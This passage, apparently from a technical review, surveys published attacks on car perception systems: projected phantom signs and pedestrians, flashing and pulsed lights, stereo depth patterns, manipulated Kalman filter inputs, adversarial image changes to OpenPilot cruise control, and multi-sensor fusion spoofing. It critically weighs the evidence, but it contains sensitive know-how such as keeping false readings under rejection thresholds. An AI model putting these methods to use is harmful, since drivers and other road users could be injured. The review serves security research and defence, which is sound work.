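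They then chose a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked like speed limit signs. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the unit did not recognise limits of 35 km/h, and attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car. When the Renault followed this car around a closed car park, the unit displayed a limit of 30 km/h. In a second test it displayed 50 km/h, but the original advertisement already contained that number, so this result is as much evidence of an ordinary recognition error as of an attack. The paper also mentions such an error on the road, where a Tesla slowed to a stop because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign.

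An attacker can also alter a traffic sign itself. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs with small, calculated changes that make a neural network misread them. In real driving, they consistently misled a commercial car's recognition system. Producing these signs takes more expertise than projecting an ordinary picture of a sign, and someone has to put them up.

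The evidence on projections and advertisements is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because overlapping teams at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran the 2019 and 2022 experiments on the same Mobileye model.

### A hazard that is not there

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues extended the work from signs to obstacles. Their phantom experiments used a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of driving computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3.

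*Phantom of the ADAS* (Paganini, 2020), an article on the news site Security Affairs, reproduces the team's first summary. The Tesla with HW 2.5 slowed from 18 to 14 mph when the team projected a human figure onto the road, and the same model crossed a yellow line towards oncoming traffic when they projected lane markings. *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, Machine Learning Times' repost of part of a WIRED article, says that the car stopped for a phantom pedestrian, but the recorded speeds show only that it slowed. The repost adds that the projections worked at night, when they were visible.

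In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe a billboard experiment that used a television screen on a university road. They inserted a stop sign into nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement, for a total of 500 milliseconds. A Tesla approaching with Autopilot engaged stopped in the middle of the road.

Accounts of this work disagree about how brief a phantom can be. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues say that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), which quotes the WIRED article, says that 125 milliseconds was enough for the Mobileye but that reliably misleading the Tesla took 420 milliseconds. These accounts can both be true if shorter images worked on the Tesla only some of the time. The 500-millisecond demonstration is the better documented result for the Tesla, and 125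 milliseconds is best treated as a figure for the Mobileye.

The Tesla Model X's radar and ultrasonic sensors did not prevent the error, even though a projection gives them nothing to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to a possible pedestrian even if only the camera detects one. Such a policy would make sense, because ignoring a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a false one. Under it, however, adding sensors would not automatically protect against phantoms.

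The brevity of a projected image matters because a Level 2 driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. If a projected pedestrian stays on the road, the driver can see that it is a picture and keep the car moving. But if it disappears after 125 milliseconds, the car may brake for something that is no longer there, and the driver can't tell whether the car has made an error or detected something they missed. The simulations by Chen and colleagues use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which is 20 times as long as the image lasts. A driver at Level 0 has a similar problem with a false speed limit, because the number can stay on the display after the image that caused it has gone.

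One of the researchers predicted that "the driver won't even notice at all", according to Machine Learning Times. These experiments tested only the cars, so they did not measure whether drivers would notice.

Researchers are still studying the threat that flat images pose to camera-only driving. In *Synthesizing and Deploying 2D Image Spoofing Attacks Against Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Bhupathiraju and colleagues present methods for generating synthetic and physical test data to support work on defences.

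### A hazard that is missed

Bright, changing light can make a camera system stop detecting a real object. Sixteen documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles prompted *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of the flashing lights on such vehicles. An attacker could switch on the same kind of lights near a target car.

In one test, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a parked Honda for 30 seconds, with the Honda's roof lights flashing during the second half. The researchers ran the video through four open-source object detectors. While the lights were off, the confidence scores for the Honda stayed above 0.9. Once the lights were on, the scores fluctuated, and those from three of the detectors dropped below 0.4 at times. One detector gave the Honda a score of 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them.

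The light scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. In another recording, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, in time with the lights, so detection of the car kept dropping out and returning. Three open-source trackers failed to make up for the lost detections.

The effect depended heavily on the lights and the surroundings. With blue lights, one detector still found the car in 90 percent of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With red and blue lights, its score fell below 0.4 in 20 percent of frames. Darkness made the scores less stable. With the camera five metres from the car, the same detector's lowest score was 0.59 in complete darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept detecting the car in both cases.

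Feldman and colleagues recorded video with seven commercial driver assistance systems, but did not test the manufacturers' own detection software. They acknowledge that their findings may not explain the Tesla crashes, for which investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing, which supports the general concern but doesn't confirm the mechanism.

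In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploited the way many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas, such as a tunnel exit. A typical high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them into one image. The short exposures preserve detail in the bright areas, and the long ones in the dark areas. The method relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures.

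A pulsing light breaks that assumption. In one sensor design the paper cites, the exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A short pulse is much more likely to fall within the longest exposure than the shortest, so the exposures record the same scene under different lighting. When the camera merges them, the result can be too bright, low in contrast or even too dark. On a home security camera, the median brightness of the image was 11.2 units with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 with pulsed light.

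The team compared seven separate cameras indoors under steady, irregularly flashing and regularly pulsed light. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames under pulsed light were at least 80 percent darker than under steady light. On the security camera, 33.7 percent of frames were that much darker. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. On a camera without HDR merging, 27 percent of frames under pulsed light were at least 50 percent darker, though only 1 percent were at least 80 percent darker, so HDR merging evidently does not explain the whole effect.

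The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, a device that runs the OpenPilot driver assistance program, in a parked car. The light was three metres directly in front of the camera. In 23 percent of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by as much as 90.8 percent. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, but glare and a dark band obscured parts of the scene.

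OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under the pulsed light it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not tell why, because they saw only the screen. The software might have failed to detect the road, or it might have correctly withheld the path because the image was unusable. The experiment therefore does not show that a driver would miss a collision warning.

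The attack's range also limits its use on the road. In simulations, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight. A car doing 30 mph covers 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second, so a roadside attacker would have little time. An attacker in a vehicle ahead could keep the light on the camera for longer.

### A wrong distance

In the simplest case, a system with one camera calculates distance from an object's apparent size:

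distance = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ height in the image

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that appears 50 pixels high is 30 metres away. If something makes the detector draw its box around the car 25 percent too tall, the estimated distance falls to 24 metres.

Early attacks used printed patterns designed to disturb a particular neural network. *pi Jack*, a 2024 study, points out that these patterns can fail when the lighting or viewing angle changes, and that their odd appearance may alert the driver. Its attack instead interferes with the perspective cues that driver assistance software uses to infer distance.

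*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that makes a car staying in its lane seem to be cutting in, which causes another vehicle's driving software to slow down or brake. The attacker covers the car with a fixed pattern that shifts the position the detector assigns to it, and this error changes as the view between the two vehicles changes. To design the pattern, the attacker needs access to the target's detection network or a similar one. The paper gives Tesla as an example of a camera-based system, but its attack targets research software.

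A stereo system compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. The distance follows from

Z = f·B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the difference in the object's position, in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a difference of 6 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away.

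To measure d, the software must find the same point in both images. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns make this difficult. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a difference of d + s or d − s fits almost as well as the correct one. In the example above, a pattern that repeats every 3 pixels could make the software choose 3 or 9 pixels instead of 6. The object would then seem to be 40 or about 13 metres away instead of 20.

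In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the apparent distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. They also report success with several stereo programs, a second commercial camera and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They used a simulator for tests at speeds up to 40 km/h.

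These results are hard to reconcile with a finding in *DepthVanish* that a patch with a simple repeating pattern had almost no effect. The software placed it at 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. Only more carefully designed patches worked. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their success to how stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for small differences between the lenses, so the details of the pattern and camera probably matter a lot. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise finds that earlier patches transferred poorly from one stereo system to another.

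Attackers can also cause a false match without a pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack with two light sources, one of which looks brighter to the left camera and the other to the right. The software matches the two bright spots as if they were one object and reports a nearby obstacle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera and left the other lens clear. The camera then detected a much closer surface in a region it had measured correctly with clean covers. This attack needs access to the camera, but the attacker doesn't have to be present afterwards.

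In the earlier collision example, a constant error of 20 metres would delay the warning by about 2.2 seconds. No experiment has yet produced such a delay in a production car by changing the distances estimated by stereo cameras.

### Which results apply to cars on sale

The clearest results from commercial products are several years old, while the 2026 attacks are further from an ordinary car on the road.

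| Attack | System under test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| False signs by projector (Nassi and colleagues, 2019) | Mobileye 630 PRO | Moving car |
| Phantom pedestrian and stop sign (Nassi and colleagues, 2020) | Tesla Model X with its own software | Moving car |
| Printed advertisement (Nassi and colleagues, 2022) | Mobileye 630 PRO | Moving car in a closed car park |
| Emergency lights (Feldman and colleagues) | Open-source detectors | Video from seven commercial systems |
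| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | Seven separate cameras and a comma 3X | Indoors, and in a parked car |
| Stereo patterns (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Two commercial stereo cameras and research software | Real driving setting and simulator |
| Camouflaged car (*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*) | Research driving software | Attack on the detection network |

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked whether attacks from earlier research still worked on newer cars. They used printed stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine.

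The stickers failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, including all 18 that involved a speed limit sign. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car model every time. In the original papers, the attacks succeeded 51.6 percent of the time on average against detection software they were not designed for. A high success rate on research software is therefore a poor guide to how a production car will respond, although one car was more vulnerable than the earlier results suggested.

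The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is too high because it counts all sales by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

Three of the four models stored signs in memory, which may partly explain the failures. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the spot, the car still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker must keep it hidden during the entire approach, because the car stores a sign after a single successful detection.

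The same memory could help an attacker who wants to add a false sign. One detection might be enough to make the car display the wrong limit after it passes the spot, long after the image has disappeared. Wang, Xie and colleagues similarly conclude from a mathematical analysis that hiding a sign is at least as hard as adding one. Their memory test used signs that were visible for at least a second, so it does not show whether these cars would store a 125-millisecond phantom.

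None of the later studies here repeated the projector or billboard experiments on a current Tesla or Mobileye system. Mobileye says its current technology gives less weight to a new sign that other cars have not followed, according to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. That might stop a drone's false speed limit, but Mobileye was describing its design, not reporting a test result. Tesla told Feldman and colleagues that its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws, does not cover adversarial changes to a car's surroundings.

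## How altered measurements become false, late or missing alerts

Tracking software filters out many isolated false readings from a radar or camera. But errors that persist, or that an attacker designs to exploit the software, can delay a warning, suppress it or trigger a false one. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers altered data inside the software instead of attacking a sensor.

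### Why one false reading often changes nothing

Tracking software keeps a record, or track, of each object around the car. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds that control these tracks. The software creates a track only after the detector has found an object in several frames, and deletes it only after the object has been missing for much longer. For video at 30 frames per second, the paper recommends settings from earlier work of 6 frames to create a track and 60 to delete one. With these settings, a phantom that appears in a single frame never becomes a track, and a real car keeps its track even if the detector misses it for a whole second.

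With these settings, an attacker who targets only the detector must fool it in 60 consecutive frames to erase an object. If an attack worked in 98 percent of frames and each frame were independent, it would work in 60 in a row only about 30 percent of the time. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next. Even so, *ControlLoc* (2024), a paper on a later attack on tracking, treats the requirement as very hard to meet.

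The thresholds for signs may be lower, as the Mobileye unit accepted projections lasting only about three frames at this rate.

### Predicting and updating a distance

Once a track exists, a tracking filter limits how far each new reading can move it. The usual type is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first predicts where the object should be by now:

predicted distance = last estimate − closing speed × time since the last reading

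If the last estimate was 30.5 metres and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the prediction 0.05 seconds later is 30 metres. The filter then updates the prediction with the new reading:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report 35 metres, and the gain is 0.3:

new estimate = 30 + 0.3 × (35 − 30) = 31.5 m

The false reading was 5 metres too long, but the estimate is only 1.5 metres too long. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how uncertain the prediction and the sensor are:

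gain = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's readings. If P is 3 square metres and R is 7 square metres, the gain is 0.3. A larger R lowers the gain, which reduces the effect of both false and true readings, so the system responds more slowly when the car ahead actually brakes.

The table continues the example. It assumes that the gain stays at 0.3 and that the filter's speed estimate remains correct.

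| Readings since the attack began | Error if only the first reading was false | Error if every reading is 5 m too long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 | 1.05 m | 2.55 m |
| 3 | 0.74 m | 3.29 m |
| 5 | 0.36 m | 4.16 m |
| 10 | 0.06 m | 4.86 m |

The filter removes random noise because the errors cancel out, but errors in the same direction do not. At 20 readings per second, the effect of a single error almost disappears within half a second (ten readings), while a steady error passes almost completely into the estimate in that time.

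Many systems also reject readings too far from the prediction. With the variances above, the difference between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of about 3.2 metres. A rule that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations would discard a reading 15 metres too long but accept one 5 metres too long. An attacker can stay below such a limit by increasing the error gradually.

Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated how large a single false reading must be to push an estimate past a safety threshold. Their filter tracks the car's own speed, and the condition is

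false reading > (threshold − (1 − gain) × last estimate) / gain

If the filter's last estimate is 25 metres per second, the threshold is 28 and the gain is 0.3, a false reading must exceed 35 to push the new estimate above the threshold. A jump of 10 metres per second between readings is easy to detect. In one simulation, the attacker instead added a small constant error to the reported speed over a sustained period. The filter followed the error, and the car eventually hit the one ahead.

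The drift in the estimate follows from the arithmetic, but the collision is harder to explain. The paper's formula implies that a car that overestimates its speed should leave a longer gap. The simulated gap widened at first, then collapsed.

An attacker can also exploit the filter's prediction step. Jia and colleagues altered video so that the detector no longer output a box around a real car and instead output a similar box slightly to one side. The false box was close enough for the software to match it to the car's existing track, and the filter estimated sideways motion from the shift. After the attack stopped, the track could keep drifting for up to two seconds, while the real car had no track for the 0.2 seconds the software needed to create a new one.

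Altering three consecutive frames worked almost every time on 20 video clips, while attacks that only targeted detection worked at most 25 percent of the time. The experiment used recorded video and a camera-only system, and it stopped at the tracking stage, so it does not show whether a warning would have changed.

### How an error delays an alert

Suppose a car warns its driver when time to collision falls to 3 seconds, and the gap to the car ahead is closing at 10 metres per second. The alert is due when the gap is 30 metres. If the estimated distance is always 10 metres too long, the system calculates 3 seconds only when the true gap is 20 metres:

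(20 m + 10 m) ÷ 10 m/s = 3 s

The gap takes one second to shrink from 30 to 20 metres, so the alert is one second late. In general, the delay is the distance error divided by the closing speed. An equal error in the other direction would make the alert sound one second early, at 40 metres.

The lost second means the driver must brake much harder. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react uses up 12 metres of the gap. After an on-time alert, 18 metres remain, and braking at 2.8 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a collision if the car ahead keeps its speed. After the late alert, only 8 metres remain, and the driver must brake at about 6.3 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react to the late alert would hit the other car before braking.

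A false velocity can do more damage than a false distance. If the system measures a closing speed of 8 metres per second instead of 10, it alerts the driver at 24 metres, 0.6 seconds late. But if it calculates that the gap is constant or growing, it has no time to collision to compare with the threshold and gives no alert.

### Planning a late or false collision warning

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) studied how an attacker could plan a series of false measurements to control a warning. The attacker aimed either to suppress a warning until a distracted driver could no longer brake in time, or to cause a false warning so that the driver would brake in front of a following car.

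The attack assumes that the attacker knows the filter's parameters, perhaps from reverse engineering, and can directly change the camera's distance and velocity measurements before they reach the filter. The attacker sees each true measurement as it arrives but does not know future ones, and cannot change the radar's measurements. Ma and colleagues left it to later work to produce the required errors physically, for example with a patch.

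The warning system came from a published MATLAB example and updated its estimates 20 times per second. It shows a green light if the car ahead is not getting closer and a yellow one if the car is approaching but still at a safe distance. The light turns red when the gap is no longer than

safe distance = 1.2·v + v² / (0.8·g)

where v is the closing speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the gap shrinks during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. The second is the distance needed to remove the closing speed by braking at 0.4 g, or about 3.9 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the safe distance is 24.8 metres.

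The attacker plans the changes with model predictive control, a method from control engineering. At each step, the attacker's program uses the filter's own motion model to predict the coming measurements. It then calculates the smallest series of changes that would produce the lights the attacker wants during a target period. It applies only the first change, waits for the next real measurement and recalculates the series.

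To make the attack hard to notice, Ma and colleagues kept the altered distances between 0 and 75 metres and the altered velocities between −30 and 30 metres per second. The program had to avoid changing the lights before the target period as far as possible. In some tests they also capped the size of each change.

In the model, the driver begins to brake when a red light has lasted 1.2 seconds, releases the brake 1.2 seconds after the light ends, and ignores yellow lights. Nothing the driver might see through the windscreen affects the result.

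Ma and colleagues tested the attack on measurements from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first scenario, the car travels at 27 metres per second behind another doing 17. The attacker replaces the first ten red lights with green ones:

| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First red light | Step 98 | Step 108 |
| Driver starts to brake | Step 122 | Step 132 |
| True gap when braking starts | 14.57 m | 9.58 m |
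| Gap needed to avoid a collision | 12.76 m | 12.76 m |

The ten-step delay lasts half a second, but under these assumptions it causes a collision. That result depends on the driver braking gently. At the 6 metres per second squared used in an earlier example, the driver would need only 8.3 metres and would avoid the car ahead.

In the second scenario, the car ahead is pulling away and no warning is due. The attacker produces red lights for two seconds, except in the first step, and the driver brakes for about two seconds. A car following 7 metres behind would close 7.84 metres in that time and hit the braking car, but only if its driver was travelling at 27 metres per second, about a quarter of a second behind, and did not react at all.

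The attack worked better when the attacker began altering measurements before the target period. Without earlier changes, one of the ten red lights still appeared in the first scenario, and the collision in the second did not happen. Starting 1.25 seconds earlier was enough to suppress all ten lights and cause the collision. A cruder attack that always made the largest permitted change also controlled the lights in the target period, but it altered many more of the lights before it. In the second scenario, it turned green lights red well before the planned moment.

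The attack was easier to detect than the limits suggest. In the first scenario it mainly altered velocity, and it suppressed all ten red lights only when the cap allowed changes of 18 metres or 18 metres per second. With a cap of 16 it suppressed four, and with a cap of 14 it suppressed none. A velocity change of 18 metres per second would make the camera report a car pulling away at 8 metres per second while the radar measured it approaching at 10. Comparing the two sensors would reveal the conflict.

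In the second scenario, the attacker raised the measured velocity and then lowered it sharply, so the filter calculated a deceleration that reached about 30 metres per second squared. That is three times the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can achieve by braking. The limits covered distance and velocity but not acceleration, so a check on the filter's output might have stopped this attack.

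### Small image changes and adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, first released in 2023, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control by altering its camera images. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the live images, for example through a malicious software update.

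The attack begins when the gap is short and the car is faster than the vehicle ahead, because accelerating is most dangerous then. It changes pixels in the part of the image that contains the vehicle ahead, and recalculates the changes as that vehicle moves. These changes make the neural network's distance estimate grow gradually, since a sudden jump would be easier to detect. The cruise control then accelerates because the vehicle ahead seems farther away than it is.

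Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each attack in CARLA. The car started at 60 mph, 75 metres behind another car that drove at 35 mph, at 50 mph, or changed between those speeds. They compared their attack with random pixel changes, changes from an existing method called Auto-PGD, and their own pixel changes made at random times. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a collision.

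| Attack | No safety interventions | Emergency braking off or using altered images | Emergency braking with its own unaltered camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated changes at chosen times | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Auto-PGD at chosen times | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes at chosen times | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated changes at random times | 3.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The two right-hand columns also include a simulated driver and limits on acceleration and braking commands.

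Zhou and colleagues report in their summary that the attack was 142.9 times as successful as a baseline. That figure compares the attack's 1,000 collisions (100 percent) with 7 (0.7 percent) for random pixels. The comparison shows that the choice of pixels matters and that the network tolerates random noise well. It is weak evidence of how dangerous the attack is compared with other serious attacks, because random noise is hardly an attack. Auto-PGD is a stronger comparison, and the new attack was 1.9 times as successful. But Zhou and colleagues had to adapt Auto-PGD to a task it was not made for and limit it to five rounds of calculation per image, so the result mainly shows an advantage when time is short.

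The random-time baseline suggests that timing matters too, but its attacks lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the others lasted as long as the dangerous conditions did. Some of the difference may therefore come from duration rather than start time.

The results with safety interventions are more relevant to a real car. The simulated emergency braking system warned the driver first, then braked in stages as time to collision fell. At 60 mph, it braked fully when time to collision was below about 2.7 seconds. When it had its own unaltered camera, it intervened in every run, but too late to prevent a collision in almost half of them.

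The simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after a collision warning or after noticing something wrong, such as unexpected acceleration, a speed more than 10 percent above the set speed or visible changes in the camera image on the display. This driver noticed every sign within a hundredth of a second, but treated the following distance as wrong only when it was very short, for example less than a car's length. A real driver watching the road at 60 mph would probably brake much sooner, while a distracted one might miss the signs.

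The success rate also depended on how small an image change the driver could notice. It was 82.6 percent if the driver noticed only average changes of 1.5 percent or more, 20.4 percent at a threshold of 1 percent, and zero at 0.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues also showed recorded videos to 30 people in a parked car. With the setting used in the main experiments, nobody said that the altered video would make them take control. This tested whether people could see the changes on a display, not whether they would notice their car getting too close to another.

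The team then used a 2020 Lexus NX fitted with a device running OpenPilot. With the car parked 10 to 50 metres behind another, the attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. For the road tests, they ran two copies of the neural network, one on normal images and one on altered images, and the two distance estimates differed by an average of 15.3 metres. In separate tests on recorded motorway video, the error was largest at close range, where there is the least time to respond. It averaged 18.65 metres when the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres and 3.73 metres when it was more than 80 metres away.

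For a complete test, the researchers built a full-size model car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres with its cruise control set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed and followed the model at about 5 mph. With the attack, it hit the model even though emergency braking activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

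This test is much stronger evidence than the simulations alone, because altered images made a real car hit an object. But it covered only one program on one car, and the attackers controlled the software that received the images. Plastic pipe also reflects radar far less than a real car does, so the Lexus's own radar may have helped less than it would in traffic.

Adding radar data to OpenPilot in the simulator reduced the distance error but did not prevent the collisions. Sensor fusion often calculates a weighted average, which keeps part of any error. If the radar correctly measures 30 metres and the altered camera estimate is 45, equal weights give 37.5 metres.

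### Which errors lead to crashes

Attack studies usually choose the errors most likely to cause harm. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of error in a simulation where a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street between five vehicles that had the right of way. The researchers altered the list of vehicles that the car's control software received, without modelling the fault or attack behind the error. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

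| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| All positions are rotated around the car | 2.52 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.23 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

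The odds of a collision were about 0.01 without injected errors, and a missing vehicle raised them to about 0.05. These figures are averages over runs in which the chance of the error occurring ranged from 1 to 50 percent. In many runs it never occurred, so the table understates the effect of an error that does.

Many errors caused no significant increase in collisions. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. Rotating the positions to the left by any angle up to 25 degrees made no significant difference, but rotating them 25 degrees to the right raised the odds more than sevenfold. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line raised the odds about sixfold, while hiding or inventing the third reduced them to about a quarter. The researchers attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the movement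 of the traffic, so rotating the positions to the left could be dangerous elsewhere.

Errors with a 1 or 5 percent chance of occurring did not significantly change the odds, but those with a 50 percent chance multiplied them by 8.5. Errors that lasted for the whole run were also more dangerous than intermittent ones, with odds 3.86 times the baseline compared with 2.34 times. This pattern resembles that of the tracking filter, although the simulation did not test one.

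The result for wrong distances does not show that they are safe. In each run, the simulation multiplied every distance by a random factor between 0 and 2, so traffic seemed too close in some runs and too far away in others. If only one of these errors is dangerous, averaging the runs would partly hide its effect. Of the two errors, only overstated distances delay a collision warning.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors shortened the smallest distance between vehicles by 1.6 metres on average, even when they did not cause more collisions. That finding is doubtful because the reduction was 1.62 metres when the error had a 1 percent chance of occurring but only 1.52 metres when the chance was 25 percent. In half of the planned test conditions, the simulation decided once per run whether the error would occur, so at 1 percent nearly all of those runs contained no error.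 Something else probably differed between the two sets of simulations.

The ranking applies to a car that drives itself through one junction using simple control software. It had no driver who might see a vehicle the system missed, and no alert that might startle someone into braking. The ranking supports the view that hiding a real vehicle can be more dangerous than faking one, but a fake vehicle could affect a human driver quite differently.

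## Attacks that combine several sensors, networks or road messages

A car with both a radar and a camera can compare their readings. If an attacker spoofs only the radar, the camera image may contradict it, and the software can reject the false reading. If both sensors report the same false object, the software may treat the match as confirmation.

Attackers can combine inputs by deceiving several sensors at once, acting at several stages inside the car, or adding false information from outside, such as radio messages about other vehicles. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. None of the studies described here tested a phantom that appears on radar and camera together, although many driver assistance systems use that pair.

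### How many sensors an attacker must deceive

The number depends on how the car combines its readings. In the simplest case, a car has one radar and one camera and follows a fixed rule:

| Rule for warning the driver | To cause a false alarm | To suppress a true warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if either sensor detects a hazard | Deceive one sensor | Deceive both |
| Warn only if both sensors detect it | Deceive both | Deceive one sensor |

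Real fusion software weighs its inputs instead of applying a yes-or-no rule, but the trade-off is similar. The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian in 2020 behaved as if it followed the first rule, since its radar had nothing to detect.

Deceiving a camera and a radar at once is harder than deceiving either alone. If each attack worked half the time, independently of the other, both would succeed only a quarter of the time. The two false signals must also match in place and time.

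### A phantom for camera and lidar

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) designed an attack that makes a camera and a lidar report the same false car or pedestrian. An infrared projector would put a pattern on the road that is visible to the camera but not to people. A second device would inject false points into the lidar's measurements.

The target was software that uses early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before looking for objects. The software calculates which camera pixel matches each lidar point and attaches that pixel's visual information to the point. A detection network then searches the combined data.

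The attacker must therefore line up the false lidar points with the false image, which requires estimating how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. Both signals must also arrive in the same fusion cycle. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), proposes the same attack and puts the tolerance at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 1.6 metres in 50 milliseconds, so the attacker would have to keep adjusting the aim.

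Khan and Hasan ran the tests on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, without using a projector, laser or car. They inserted pictures of cars or pedestrians into the camera images and added matching clusters of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection software was a pre-trained system based on PointPillars, a widely used neural network. An attempt counted as a success if the software detected the right type of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

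| Phantom | Attempts | Detected as real | Mean confidence when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 (88.0%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 (83.0%) | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

The pedestrian scores were only slightly above the threshold, so a stricter system might have rejected many of these phantoms.

A bigger weakness is that Khan and Hasan report no comparison with false lidar points alone, a false image alone, or two signals that did not line up. PointPillars was originally a network for lidar data only, and the phantoms came from a library of real cars and pedestrians, so the network might have accepted the lidar points whatever the camera image contained. The experiment shows that the software accepts realistic false data, but not that it does so because the sensors agree.

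The physical attack would also face obstacles that the simulation left out. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, infrared light weakens over distance and can overload the camera's sensor instead of forming a clear image. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector would need much more power. The lidar device would have to time its pulses precisely. The researchers do not claim that the attack would work on a real road.

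### Simpler ways to defeat sensor fusion

An attacker may be able to fool several sensors with one type of object. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) hid a real vehicle from lidar, camera and radar using cardboard with metal foil and a coloured patch. The tilted foil reflects radar waves away from the receiver, so the vehicle's echo drops below the detection threshold. The patch disturbs the network that analyses the camera images, and the object's surface changes the pattern of lidar points.

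Drones could hold these objects at calculated positions near the vehicle. On a real self-driving test vehicle, two small objects were enough to keep the vehicle ahead hidden. Further tests with the Baidu Apollo driving software indicated that the attack could lead to a collision. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software and could choose the road and the weather.

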